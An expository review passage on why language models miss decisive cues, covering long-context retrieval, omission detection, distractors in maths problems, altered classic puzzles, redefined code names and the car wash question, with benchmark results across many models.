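Small open models still do poorly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more ordinary question-answering test, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range, so length alone explains a small part of the NoLiMa drop. The paper's method adjusts how the model encodes token positions, depending on the question. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa scores to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000, which is still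 a drop of about half.

The larger models of 2025 and 2026 are far better, though very uneven. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, extended NoLiMa to texts of a million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens) and asked models to cite the lines behind their answers. In one version, a second needle stated the connecting fact, so the text contained everything needed to answer. The table shows how often each model cited each needle.

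| Model | Cited the fact about the character | Cited the connecting fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11.8% | 6.5% |

The low figures in the right-hand column are hard to interpret, because a model that learned in training what brandade contains doesn't need the second needle and may leave it out. The left-hand column is better evidence, because no model could have learned in training that Stuart is vegan. In that column, the best and worst models differ by almost 90 percentage points, and two of the weakest have open weights, so anyone can deploy them.

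Banerjee and colleagues also changed the second needle so that it contradicted common knowledge, while telling the models to answer only from the text. This made the retrieval test a test of whether the models could override the default answer from their own knowledge. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8% and Nemotron from 12% to 5%, but both were already so inaccurate that most of their errors came from failing to find the needles. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed highly accurate but cited the right lines less often. The outcome presumably depends in part on which attention heads have more influence, since some promote the answer in the prompt and others promote the answer from memory.

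The same researchers built a second test that placed the two facts needed to answer a question among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every length up to a million characters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93% to 100% at lengths up to 700,000. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the high scores to how little the other facts resembled the two that mattered. So these models have little trouble with long texts if nothing else in them looks like the answer.

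*UNREAL* (2026) varied resemblance more directly. It always included the passage with the answer, and added either random passages or ones that a search system had retrieved as relevant to the question. The retrieved passages lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number of passages. The formula's ten near-matches have the same effect for the same reason, although *UNREAL* measured answers and not attention weights, so other explanations are possible. For example, a model might attend to the right passage and still choose a plausible wrong answer.

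Many commercial systems run such a search before the model reads anything and pass on only the passages that best match the question, so a decisive cue may never reach the model. Banerjee and colleagues measured how much text their search had to return to be certain of including the needle. For questions that needed the extra inference, this rose from 1,900 characters in a 10,000-character text to over 202,000 characters, a fifth of the document, in a million-character one. On a separate set of questions about news articles, the top ten passages contained at least one required fact for 82% of questions but all the required facts for only 19%.

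Finding the cue may not be enough either. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell as the text got longer, even when the models retrieved the evidence perfectly. But asking for line citations raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models on the long NoLiMa texts by 9 to 19 percentage points. The request didn't change the text, so in those cases the models had been able to find the cue but hadn't. GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing, which suggests that for some models the difficulty is more basic.

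### When the deciding fact is missing

Sometimes the decisive cue is something missing, such as a signature on a consent form. The missing signature has no key, so the attention formula gives it no score. The weights must add up to 1, so they all go to the text that is present.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that a very simple computer program could do. The model gets an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and has to list the missing lines. The documents are number sequences, poems and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to software). In one number sequence, for example, 117, 121, 125 becomes 117, 125. The average prompt is only 5,000 tokens long.

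Fu and colleagues scored the answers by F1, a measure that combines the share of missing lines a model finds with the share of its listed lines that are actually missing. A model therefore can't do well by copying the whole original. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on pull requests. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, scored 100% on the ordinary needle test at this length but 14.7% on this test.

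As a control, the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and pull requests as often as they had removed lines, and asked three of the models to find them. The models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the pull requests. Their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average. Oddly, the models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that a run of consecutive omissions is easier to reproduce than many isolated ones.

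Their explanation is that removed text leaves nothing for the model to attend to. They tested this by putting the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. These gains fit the explanation but don't isolate it, because the marker also shows where the gaps are, which would make the task easier for any reader. GPT-4.1-mini still scored only about half with every gap marked, so part of the difficulty must have another cause, perhaps keeping the two documents aligned.

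A later result suggests that attention is not a hard limit. In a rerun of AbsenceBench reported in *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making AI evaluations reproducible, Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but only between 23% and 45% on pull requests. A model can get around the missing key by looking for each line of the original in the copy, which turns one question about absence into many about presence. It is less clear why this doesn't work for pull requests. Near-matches may be the problem there too, since many lines of code, such as closing brackets, look alike.

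AbsenceBench gives the model both documents, but in practice the complete version seldom exists. For example, software now drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, and a second model, the judge, often checks each note against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower than the other, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of the judge got 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered fact, but 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

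Judges normally see one note rather than a pair, and in that setting they did worse. At a false-alarm rate that a clinic could tolerate, the best of the eight flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the perfect ones, a difference well within chance. Omissions were hardest to detect when the original note had stated the fact twice. When the researchers removed the main statement and left a passing mention elsewhere, even the best judge was close to guessing. In an earlier experiment on a different task, doctors overlooked omissions about as often as other errors, so the particular difficulty with omissions may be specific to models.

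Rewording the prompt and taking repeated votes hardly helped. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one did help, though it still missed most omissions. A system built on this method caught 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of clean notes. A single prompt that carried out the same steps caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. That prompt also had a reasoning budget, which the original eight judges lacked, so the listing may not account for all of the improvement.

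### Irrelevant details that look like data

The opposite error is to use an irrelevant detail, or distractor. The standard tests add one to a school maths problem. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes the earliest of them, GSM-IC, as adding sentences that sound plausible but don't affect the solution. In an example from the original 2023 paper by Shi and colleagues, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, and the distractor is that Maria's monthly rent is $10. Maria's rent has no effect on Lucy's balance, which is $76. An OpenAI model of the time, given worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, solved 95% of the original problems and about 72% of the versions with a distractor.

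*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) includes GSM-NoOp, a set of math problems whose distractors are harder to dismiss. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Several models subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy on GSM-NoOp fell by up to 65%, with a drop of 17.5% even for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

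These experiments didn't show why an extra clause does harm. The clause makes the problem longer, adds a number and suggests an operation, and any of these might be the cause. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates them by comparing new clauses in the style of GSM-NoOp, proposed by Claude Opus 4.7, to filler of the same length, with and without a number.

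| Added text | Loss of accuracy, direct answer | Loss of accuracy, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Filler without a number | None measurable | None measurable |
| Filler with a number | 6.7 points | 5.2 points |
| Clause in the style of GSM-NoOp | About 10 points | About 10 points |

Extra length did no harm here, but one added clause is much shorter than a NoLiMa document. The number alone accounts for more than half of the loss. The rest comes from what the clause appears to mean, since the filler and the GSM-NoOp clauses contained the same numbers. Writing out the reasoning helped a little with the filler but not noticeably with the GSM-NoOp clauses. Longer reasoning can amplify some distractors. Misleading sentences also lower scores on medical questions.

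The kiwi error is more like an override than it first appears. In ordinary school problems, nearly every number is needed for the solution, and "but five of them" usually introduces something to subtract. A model that answers 185 has followed this pattern without using the words "smaller than average", which make the number irrelevant and should block the subtraction. The kiwi problem does differ from the car wash question in that the model needs to do less with the text rather than more.

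Distractors can also cause models to miss the facts that matter. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated word problems about people who own, eat and swap apples, then mixed in irrelevant statements about other people, such as that someone is generous and enjoys sharing food. Models sometimes overlooked an essential statement when irrelevant ones surrounded it. They also missed occurrences when counting words in long passages. OpenAI's o1 was almost always right for passages of around 150 words, at least when it had five attempts, but its accuracy dropped below 40% when it had to count three or more words in passages of 2,000. Counting errors have other causes too, but the models interpreted the task correctly.

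The apple problems show that using the wrong detail and missing the right one can happen in the same prompt. This seems contradictory only if one thinks of attention as a measure of relevance. A detail is relevant if changing it would change the correct answer. If six of Oliver's kiwis were small, the total would still be 190, whereas if Stuart ate fish, he could eat the brandade. A head makes no such comparison. It scores a token by how well its key matches the query, and training has shaped both so that they pick out the kinds of detail that usually mattered in similar texts. The match is often good, but it can fail in either direction:

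| Detail | Looks like the usual data for the question | Changes the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy deposits $15 | Yes | Yes |
| Five kiwis are smaller than average | Yes | No |
| Stuart is vegan | No | Yes |
| Someone enjoys sharing food | No | No |

Salience is no better a guide to relevance. Some prompts tell a model to remove irrelevant context before answering. If the model filters by resemblance, it may delete Stuart's veganism and keep the five small kiwis. Telling it to treat every unusual detail as important would help with Stuart, but could also make it more likely to subtract the five kiwis.

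## Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

Famous puzzles are convenient for paired tests because a model's training data probably includes both the puzzle and its solution many times. People first tried this informally, by posting altered puzzles online with the odd replies they got. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024) collects dozens of such prompts, each a slight variation on a well-known riddle, paradox or thought experiment.

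In one altered version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five dead people, and pulling a lever would send it towards one living person. In the original, all five are alive, so the dilemma is whether to kill one person to save five. In the altered version, pulling the lever kills someone and saves nobody. A reply that recommends pulling it because five lives outweigh one answers the original puzzle instead of the altered one.

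In cpldcpu's proposed explanation, the model recognises the famous version from its wording, because training text contains it so often, and gives the stored solution without working through the problem as stated. This would be knowledge overshadowing on the scale of a whole puzzle, with dozens of familiar words pointing to one solution and a single word pointing away from it. Some replies alternate between the famous and changed versions, so the changed word can affect the reply even when the model still gives the familiar solution.

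### A Monty Hall problem where staying is right

In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors. The host, who knows what is behind them, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a swap. The contestant should accept. The first pick is right in only a third of games, and in the rest the remaining door hides the car. The *Misguided Attention* collection includes an inverse version:

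| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the doors | One car, two goats | One donkey, two cars |
| The host reveals | A goat | A car |
| Best way to win a car | Swap | Stay |
| Chance of winning that way | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In 300 games of the altered version, the contestant first picks a car about 200 times and the donkey about 100 times. If the host always reveals a car, staying wins a car in about 200 games and swapping wins one in about 100. According to cpldcpu, most models proposed a strategy for winning the donkey instead of a car. The usual argument for swapping gives the first door a one-third chance of hiding the prize and the other door a two-thirds chance, but in this version those are the chances of finding the donkey.

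However, the altered prompt does not specify that the host knows what is behind the doors. A host who opened one of the other doors at random would reveal a car in all 100 games where the contestant holds the donkey, but in only 100 of the 200 where the contestant holds a car. Staying and swapping would then be equally good. "Stay" is the right answer only if the reader assumes that the host knows, as in the original puzzle, so a model that answers "it makes no difference" may have read the prompt very closely.

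*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) introduces a variant without this gap. The doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep that a billionaire would pay a lot to get back, and the contestant wants the golden one. The host knows where the car is but can't tell the sheep apart. The host randomly opens one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, revealing the ordinary one.

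Suppose the contestant plays 600 games and picks the car, the golden sheep and the ordinary sheep 200 times each. The host shows the ordinary sheep all 200 times the contestant picks the golden one, because it is the only sheep left to show. The host also shows it about 100 of the times the contestant picks the car, but never when the contestant has picked it. The host therefore shows the ordinary sheep in about 300 games, and the contestant has the golden sheep in 200 of them, so staying wins the golden sheep two times in three. Several models still gave the classic answer and switched.

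### Scores on original and altered versions

A collection of failures can't show how common the error is, so several teams built larger sets of original and altered problems. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, had 17 people collect simple problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level, and change a condition in each so that it needed a different approach. The contributors could not change only the numbers. In one original, two cars set out from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The resulting test, RoR-Bench, has 158 text pairs and 57 pairs based on images.

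For the *Unpuzzles* test, Malek and colleagues altered 97 hard puzzles to make them trivial. One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, which turns every chameleon maroon.

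The table gives some results from these two tests and from the altered riddles that Fascendini and colleagues wrote, as percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoR-Bench, text | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 |
| RoR-Bench, text | o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 |
| Unpuzzles | GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| Unpuzzles | o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| Unpuzzles | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
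| Unpuzzles | o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |
| Riddles | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Riddles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Riddles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

The model o1 solved 30% of the altered problems in RoR-Bench and 60% of those in Unpuzzles, so scores from different tests can't be compared. The gap between scores on the original and altered problems within one test is more informative. It averaged 52 percentage points across the models in RoR-Bench.

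In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and tested 11 models on them. They describe accuracy on the originals as near perfect. On the altered versions, o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 reasons at length before answering. It solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. The two models differ in other ways too, so the longer reasoning may not explain the whole gap. In RoR-Bench, switching on extended reasoning made almost no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 26.8% on the altered problems without it and 25.1% with it.

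Models did worst when the change left a problem with no solution. RoR-Bench has 32 such text items, including one about finding the ball with a different weight using an inaccurate balance. The best model, o1, recognised only 13.8% of them as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 recognised 3.1%. A simpler example, from the *Misguided Attention* collection, is to measure 4 litres with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug. Filling, emptying and pouring between these jugs produces only multiples of 6 litres, but most models tried various combinations anyway. Nearly every puzzle in print has a solution, so a model that has learned this general pattern will tend to supply one, even if it has not stored a solution to that particular puzzle.

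The models tested in RoR-Bench, Phantom Recall and Unpuzzles date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the riddle experiment, published in June 2026, does not cover models released since. Models can now solve most of the original puzzles and most ordinary probability exercises. On 50 exercises from a university textbook, nine of the 16 model configurations that Avena and colleagues tested scored above 99%. Scores on altered puzzles have also risen quickly. On Unpuzzles they rose from 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 74.2% for o3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to solving the altered riddle test, with a score of 86%. The 20% to 30% scores on RoR-Bench are therefore a poor guide to current systems, which may well solve most of these problems.

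### How much of the error is memory

A wrong answer to an altered puzzle could come from memory of the original, but the model might also be unable to solve the altered version in any wording. Separating these requires changing the wording and the answer independently:

| | Original answer | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar wording** | The classic puzzle | The altered puzzle |
| **New wording** | A masked puzzle | A reworded altered puzzle |

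Avena and colleagues compared the two kinds of puzzle in the left-hand column by rewriting classic probability paradoxes as different stories with the same mathematics. Models were almost perfect on the classics, apart from Simpson's paradox, but their performance fell by more than 20% on the masked versions. Memory had therefore been helping with the originals. The true effect may be larger, because some of the stronger models recognised the source of the masked puzzles. An override can show up in the golden-sheep problem, which changes the answer as well as the story, but not in a masked puzzle, where the stored answer is still correct.

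The right-hand column is the better test of whether memory does harm. Malek and colleagues took 64 of their altered puzzles and reworded them with the logic intact. The chameleons, for instance, became Spurs, Arsenal and Chelsea fans. All nine models did better with the new wording. Here are six of them, again in percent, with the net share of errors that the rewording removed:

| Model | Altered, familiar wording | Altered, new wording | Errors removed |
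|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 | 52 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53 | 70 | 36 |
| o1 | 50 | 59 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 66 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67 | 73 | 18 |
| o3 | 75 | 80 | 20 |

The gains are all in the same direction, which supports the memory explanation, but most of the errors remained. o3's gain amounts to only about three of the 64 problems. On this subset, o3 also did slightly better on the altered puzzles than on the originals, of which it solved 73%.

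Human annotators checked the replies for material from the original puzzle or its solution. Of o1's 39 wrong replies to Unpuzzles, 22 were nearly the original solution and another 10 contained parts of it. Together these make up 82% of its errors, far more than the 18% that went away when the puzzles were reworded.

Both results can be true. A model may still recall the chameleon solution when given a puzzle about football fans with the same structure, in which case rewording underestimates the effect of memory. A model may also use a remembered solution because it can't find its own, in which case removing the memory wouldn't make its answer right. The annotators found the same material in six of o1's correct replies, where counting final answers would not detect it. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes" but argued from the quantity used in the original's impossibility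 proof, without pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons.

Whether a model has memorised the original riddle doesn't determine how it answers the altered one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised more of the genuine riddles than the other seven models. On the altered versions, Claude kept looking for a trick in about 78% of its answers and Gemini in about 3%. Something in Gemini's training or processing evidently kept it from falling back on the memorised solution. This may have been hidden reasoning. The models were supposed to answer without it, but Fascendini and colleagues describe switching it off only for Qwen, and Google's Pro models normally reason by default. Hidden reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 47% of the altered riddles right.

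### Typos and unclear questions

A more charitable explanation is that the model notices the change but takes it for a typo. Someone who writes "away from" in a standard problem about two cars may have meant "towards". Yan and colleagues tested this by telling models that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and asking for a strictly literal answer. This narrowed the average gap between original and altered problems only from 52 to 47 points. It helped o1 more, raising its score on altered problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, so some of that model's errors may come from correcting supposed typos. The instruction also made some models read ordinary problems too literally, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the originals fell from 81.9% to 44.4%.

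The altered medical-ethics puzzles are harder to explain as typo correction, because the changes are too deliberate. In the transfusion case, the researchers wrote that the parents had consented. Mount Sinai describes another puzzle from the same experiment, based on a 1970s riddle. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The solution is that the surgeon is his mother, which many people miss because they picture a man. The researchers rewrote the riddle to state explicitly that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

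A person assumes by default that the surgeon in this riddle is a man, but a model that has read the riddle and its solution many times defaults to the twist. The paper by Soffer and colleagues behind the press release is more systematic than these examples suggest. Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025) quotes the paper's description of the design, in which the team ran each question 10 times on seven models.

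Some errors may be due to flawed questions. One genuine riddle in the set by Fascendini and colleagues mentions a railroad crossing and ends, "Can you spell that without any R's?" The trick is to spell the word "that". The altered version replaces "R's" with "T's", and the answer key lists this as impossible because "that" contains a T. But "Railroad Crossing" contains no T, so a model that takes "that" to mean those two words could reasonably answer yes and be marked wrong.

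The scoring rule can greatly affect results on riddles like these. People scored 50.5% on the genuine riddles when any valid solution counted, but 36.7% when only the intended answers did. The models' deficit on altered riddles appeared under both rules, and under the looser rule 90.8% of their errors on those riddles came from looking for a trick. Ambiguity alone would be unlikely to push errors so consistently in one direction.

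Mukhopadhyay and colleagues dealt with ambiguity by revising any puzzle to which a model gave an unintended but valid answer, and by rewriting 43 open questions as closed ones. In one puzzle, a man and his dog stand on opposite banks of a river on a hot day in heavy rain, and the dog crosses without a bridge or wetting its fur. The open question, how the dog crossed, invites the stock answer that the river was frozen. The closed version asks whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald. This makes the answer easier to score, but it also mentions the possibility the model had overlooked, so a higher score on the closed version could come from the hint.

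Translation can introduce ambiguity too. In the published English version of the altered two-car problem, the cars travel "in the opposite directions", which could also describe cars approaching each other. The Chinese wording clearly means that they drive apart, so o1's failure on the English version is weaker evidence than its failure on the Chinese one.

### Familiar names redefined in program code

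These disputes rarely arise with program code, because the rules of the language determine what a program does, however oddly it is written. In Python, `len` normally returns the length of a piece of text and `print` displays it. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names, so `print("river")` then returns 5 and `len("river")` displays the word.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, placed swaps of this kind before otherwise ordinary Python functions. The models tended to favour continuations that used the names in their usual sense, and some became more confident in the wrong continuation as they got larger. Those models are now several generations old.

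A redefinition can also change a rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work out the results of programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 did worse than with normal Python. *PLSemanticsBench* (2025) gave models written rules for a small programming language, then altered the rules. Models that followed the standard rules well did worse with the altered ones.

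A model can show a drop of this kind even when it usually applies the new rule. If a program uses a redefined element 20 times, a model that applies the new meaning correctly 98% of the time, independently at each use, would get all 20 right in only about 67% of such programs. The wrong outputs are more informative than the score. In the list [4, 7, 9], item 1 is 4 under the new numbering and 7 in ordinary Python. A model that answers 7 has probably used the familiar rule, while an answer of 9 suggests some other mistake.

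## Unstated conditions and the car wash question

An altered puzzle usually contains the word that changes its answer. On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user posted a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. It contains no such word, so the reader has to infer the deciding fact from the goal.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models the question through Opper, a service that connects developers to models from many companies. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On the first run, 11 models chose driving. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models) were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right.

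Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers correctly. A model that answers "drive" 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never doing so in ten runs, so some of the 33 may occasionally be right. The result is firmer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the 33, because Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, got no correct answers from it in another 20 trials before adding instructions that helped.

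Most of the wrong answers recommended walking because it saves fuel over such a short distance. Some of the right answers were reasoned just as badly. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on its first run because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten reruns, it gave much the same response but chose walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. A model can therefore choose correctly without using the decisive cue, or mention the cue and still choose wrongly.

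Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments online, gave the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better in the ten-run test. But more than a quarter of the people chose walking, so the question is harder, or easier to misread in a hurry, than the jokes about it suggest.

### How distance and goal combine

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues scored seven open-weight models by the log-odds of "walk" against "drive". A positive score means the model favours walking.

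The March 2026 version of the paper claimed that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. To get such ratios, the researchers replaced the phrase about the distance or the phrase about the goal and compared how far each replacement moved the score. The later version shows that the ratio depends heavily on the replacement text:

| Model | Blank | Vaguer phrase | Opposite meaning |
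|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.6 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3 | 2.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

Both ends of the original range come from replacing phrases with ones of opposite meaning. The distance changed from 100 metres to 100 kilometres, while the goal changed only from washing the car to buying a coffee. These edits aren't comparable in size, so the ratio is weak evidence of how a model weighs the original phrases. With the vaguer phrases, the goal had twice as much influence as the distance on GPT-OSS-120B. Li and colleagues now treat the ratios only as a qualitative ranking.

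Their distance sweeps are more informative. They varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both in the car wash question and in a question about getting coffee, where either way of travelling works. The preference for walking faded with distance in both, and the curves had similar shapes. A simple formula describes this:

$$s(d) = f(d) + \delta$$

Here $s(d)$ is the car wash score at distance $d$, $f(d)$ is the coffee-shop score, and $\delta$ is a roughly constant negative shift from the change of errand.

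If a model acted on the fact that the car has to be at the car wash, its score should be a nearly flat line well below zero, because walking leaves the car at home whether the trip is 10 metres or 10 kilometres. A shift in the curve instead preserves the influence of distance and only makes the model switch to driving at a shorter distance. Qwen3-32B, for example, first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. At 1 kilometre it still favoured walking to the car wash.

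Under the formula, a model answers correctly whenever $f(d)$ is smaller than the size of the shift. That can happen because the shift is large or because the model never had much of a preference for walking:

| Model | Coffee shop, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift, all distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 |
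| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to prefer driving at 100 metres, the distance in the test question, and it did so in all six phrasings. Its average shift was only a quarter of Qwen3-4B's, but this was enough to produce the right answer because its default preference for walking was weak. Its coffee-shop score at 10 metres was +0.9, which makes "walk" about 2.5 times as probable as "drive". Its car wash curve still followed its coffee-shop curve closely, with a correlation of 0.92.

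The constant shift is an approximation. Correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, but not whether they are equally steep. For five of the seven models, the gap between the curves was wider at 10 metres than on average. Qwen3-8B's gap, for example, was 8.8 at 10 metres and 4.9 on average. The goal therefore flattened some of the curves slightly, but not nearly enough to make the distance irrelevant.

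Li and colleagues found similar shapes when the errand was buying petrol or replacing a flat tyre. The tyre question is a weaker test because its official answer, "drive", is debatable. Driving on a flat tyre can damage the wheel, and Li and colleagues elsewhere cite it as an action whose precondition is not met.

Models did better in two sweeps that tested other kinds of condition. In one, the cheaper of two venues couldn't provide the service the person needed, and five of six models rejected it at every price difference. In the other, someone had to get a large purchase home, and four of six models rejected carrying it at every distance. The curves again resembled those for ordinary errands, but the shift was large enough to produce the right choice throughout. Under the formula, a decisive cue can therefore produce the right choice in practice, as long as its shift exceeds the strongest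 default against it.

These scores don't always predict what a model will write. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving for every phrasing of the car wash question, but it chose driving in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. Li and colleagues measured the preference before the model wrote anything, whereas Wunderlich asked for reasoning. The wording and distance also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

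### Five kinds of unstated condition

The same paper includes a 500-prompt set, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which covers five families of condition. Li and colleagues ran 14 models ten times on each prompt. The table gives average accuracy on the basic prompts in which the condition applies.

| Family | Example of the condition | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
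| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

Presence was by far the hardest family, though scores on it ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Presence may be harder because the other conditions tend to make the tempting action look bad in itself, as with carrying a sofa, which is obviously hard. Walking 50 metres to a car wash is easy, and it fails only because the car is left behind.

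Accuracy was also higher when the default was weaker. In 19 scenarios with stronger and weaker versions of the same tempting detail, average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong version and 84.3% with the weak one. In the car wash scenario, the strong version put the car wash "literally 50 meters" from the front door, and the weak one put it about 2 miles away. The shift formula predicts this difference, since the same $\delta$ can overcome a weaker default more easily.

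HOB is less suited to comparing prompts with and without the condition. Its two versions differ in length by ten words on average, so an error could come from other changes in the text. An early headline result, that no model exceeded 75%, also needs careful interpretation because it counted a prompt as solved only if all ten answers were correct, and it combined prompts with the condition, prompts without it, and controls. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.6% on that measure, but 84.5% on the basic prompts in which the condition applied.

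### Does the decision change when the condition goes away?

Li and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios as CORE-100, a set of 100 closely matched pairs. The two versions in each pair differ in length by at most two words. The human raters came from a pool of 22 trained annotators. Of 141 candidates, 41 did not make the set, including HOB's own car wash scenario, which failed validation even after a rewrite. Rapidata's result makes this failure less surprising, because if each rater had a 71.5% chance of choosing "drive", a panel of five would produce the required four votes only about 56% of the time.

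The researchers ran ten models seven times on each prompt in July 2026. As before, $p_A$ and $p_R$ are the rates of choosing the required action with and without the condition, and $S$ is selectivity.

| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| *Human raters* | *0.965* | *0.098* | *0.867* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
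| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
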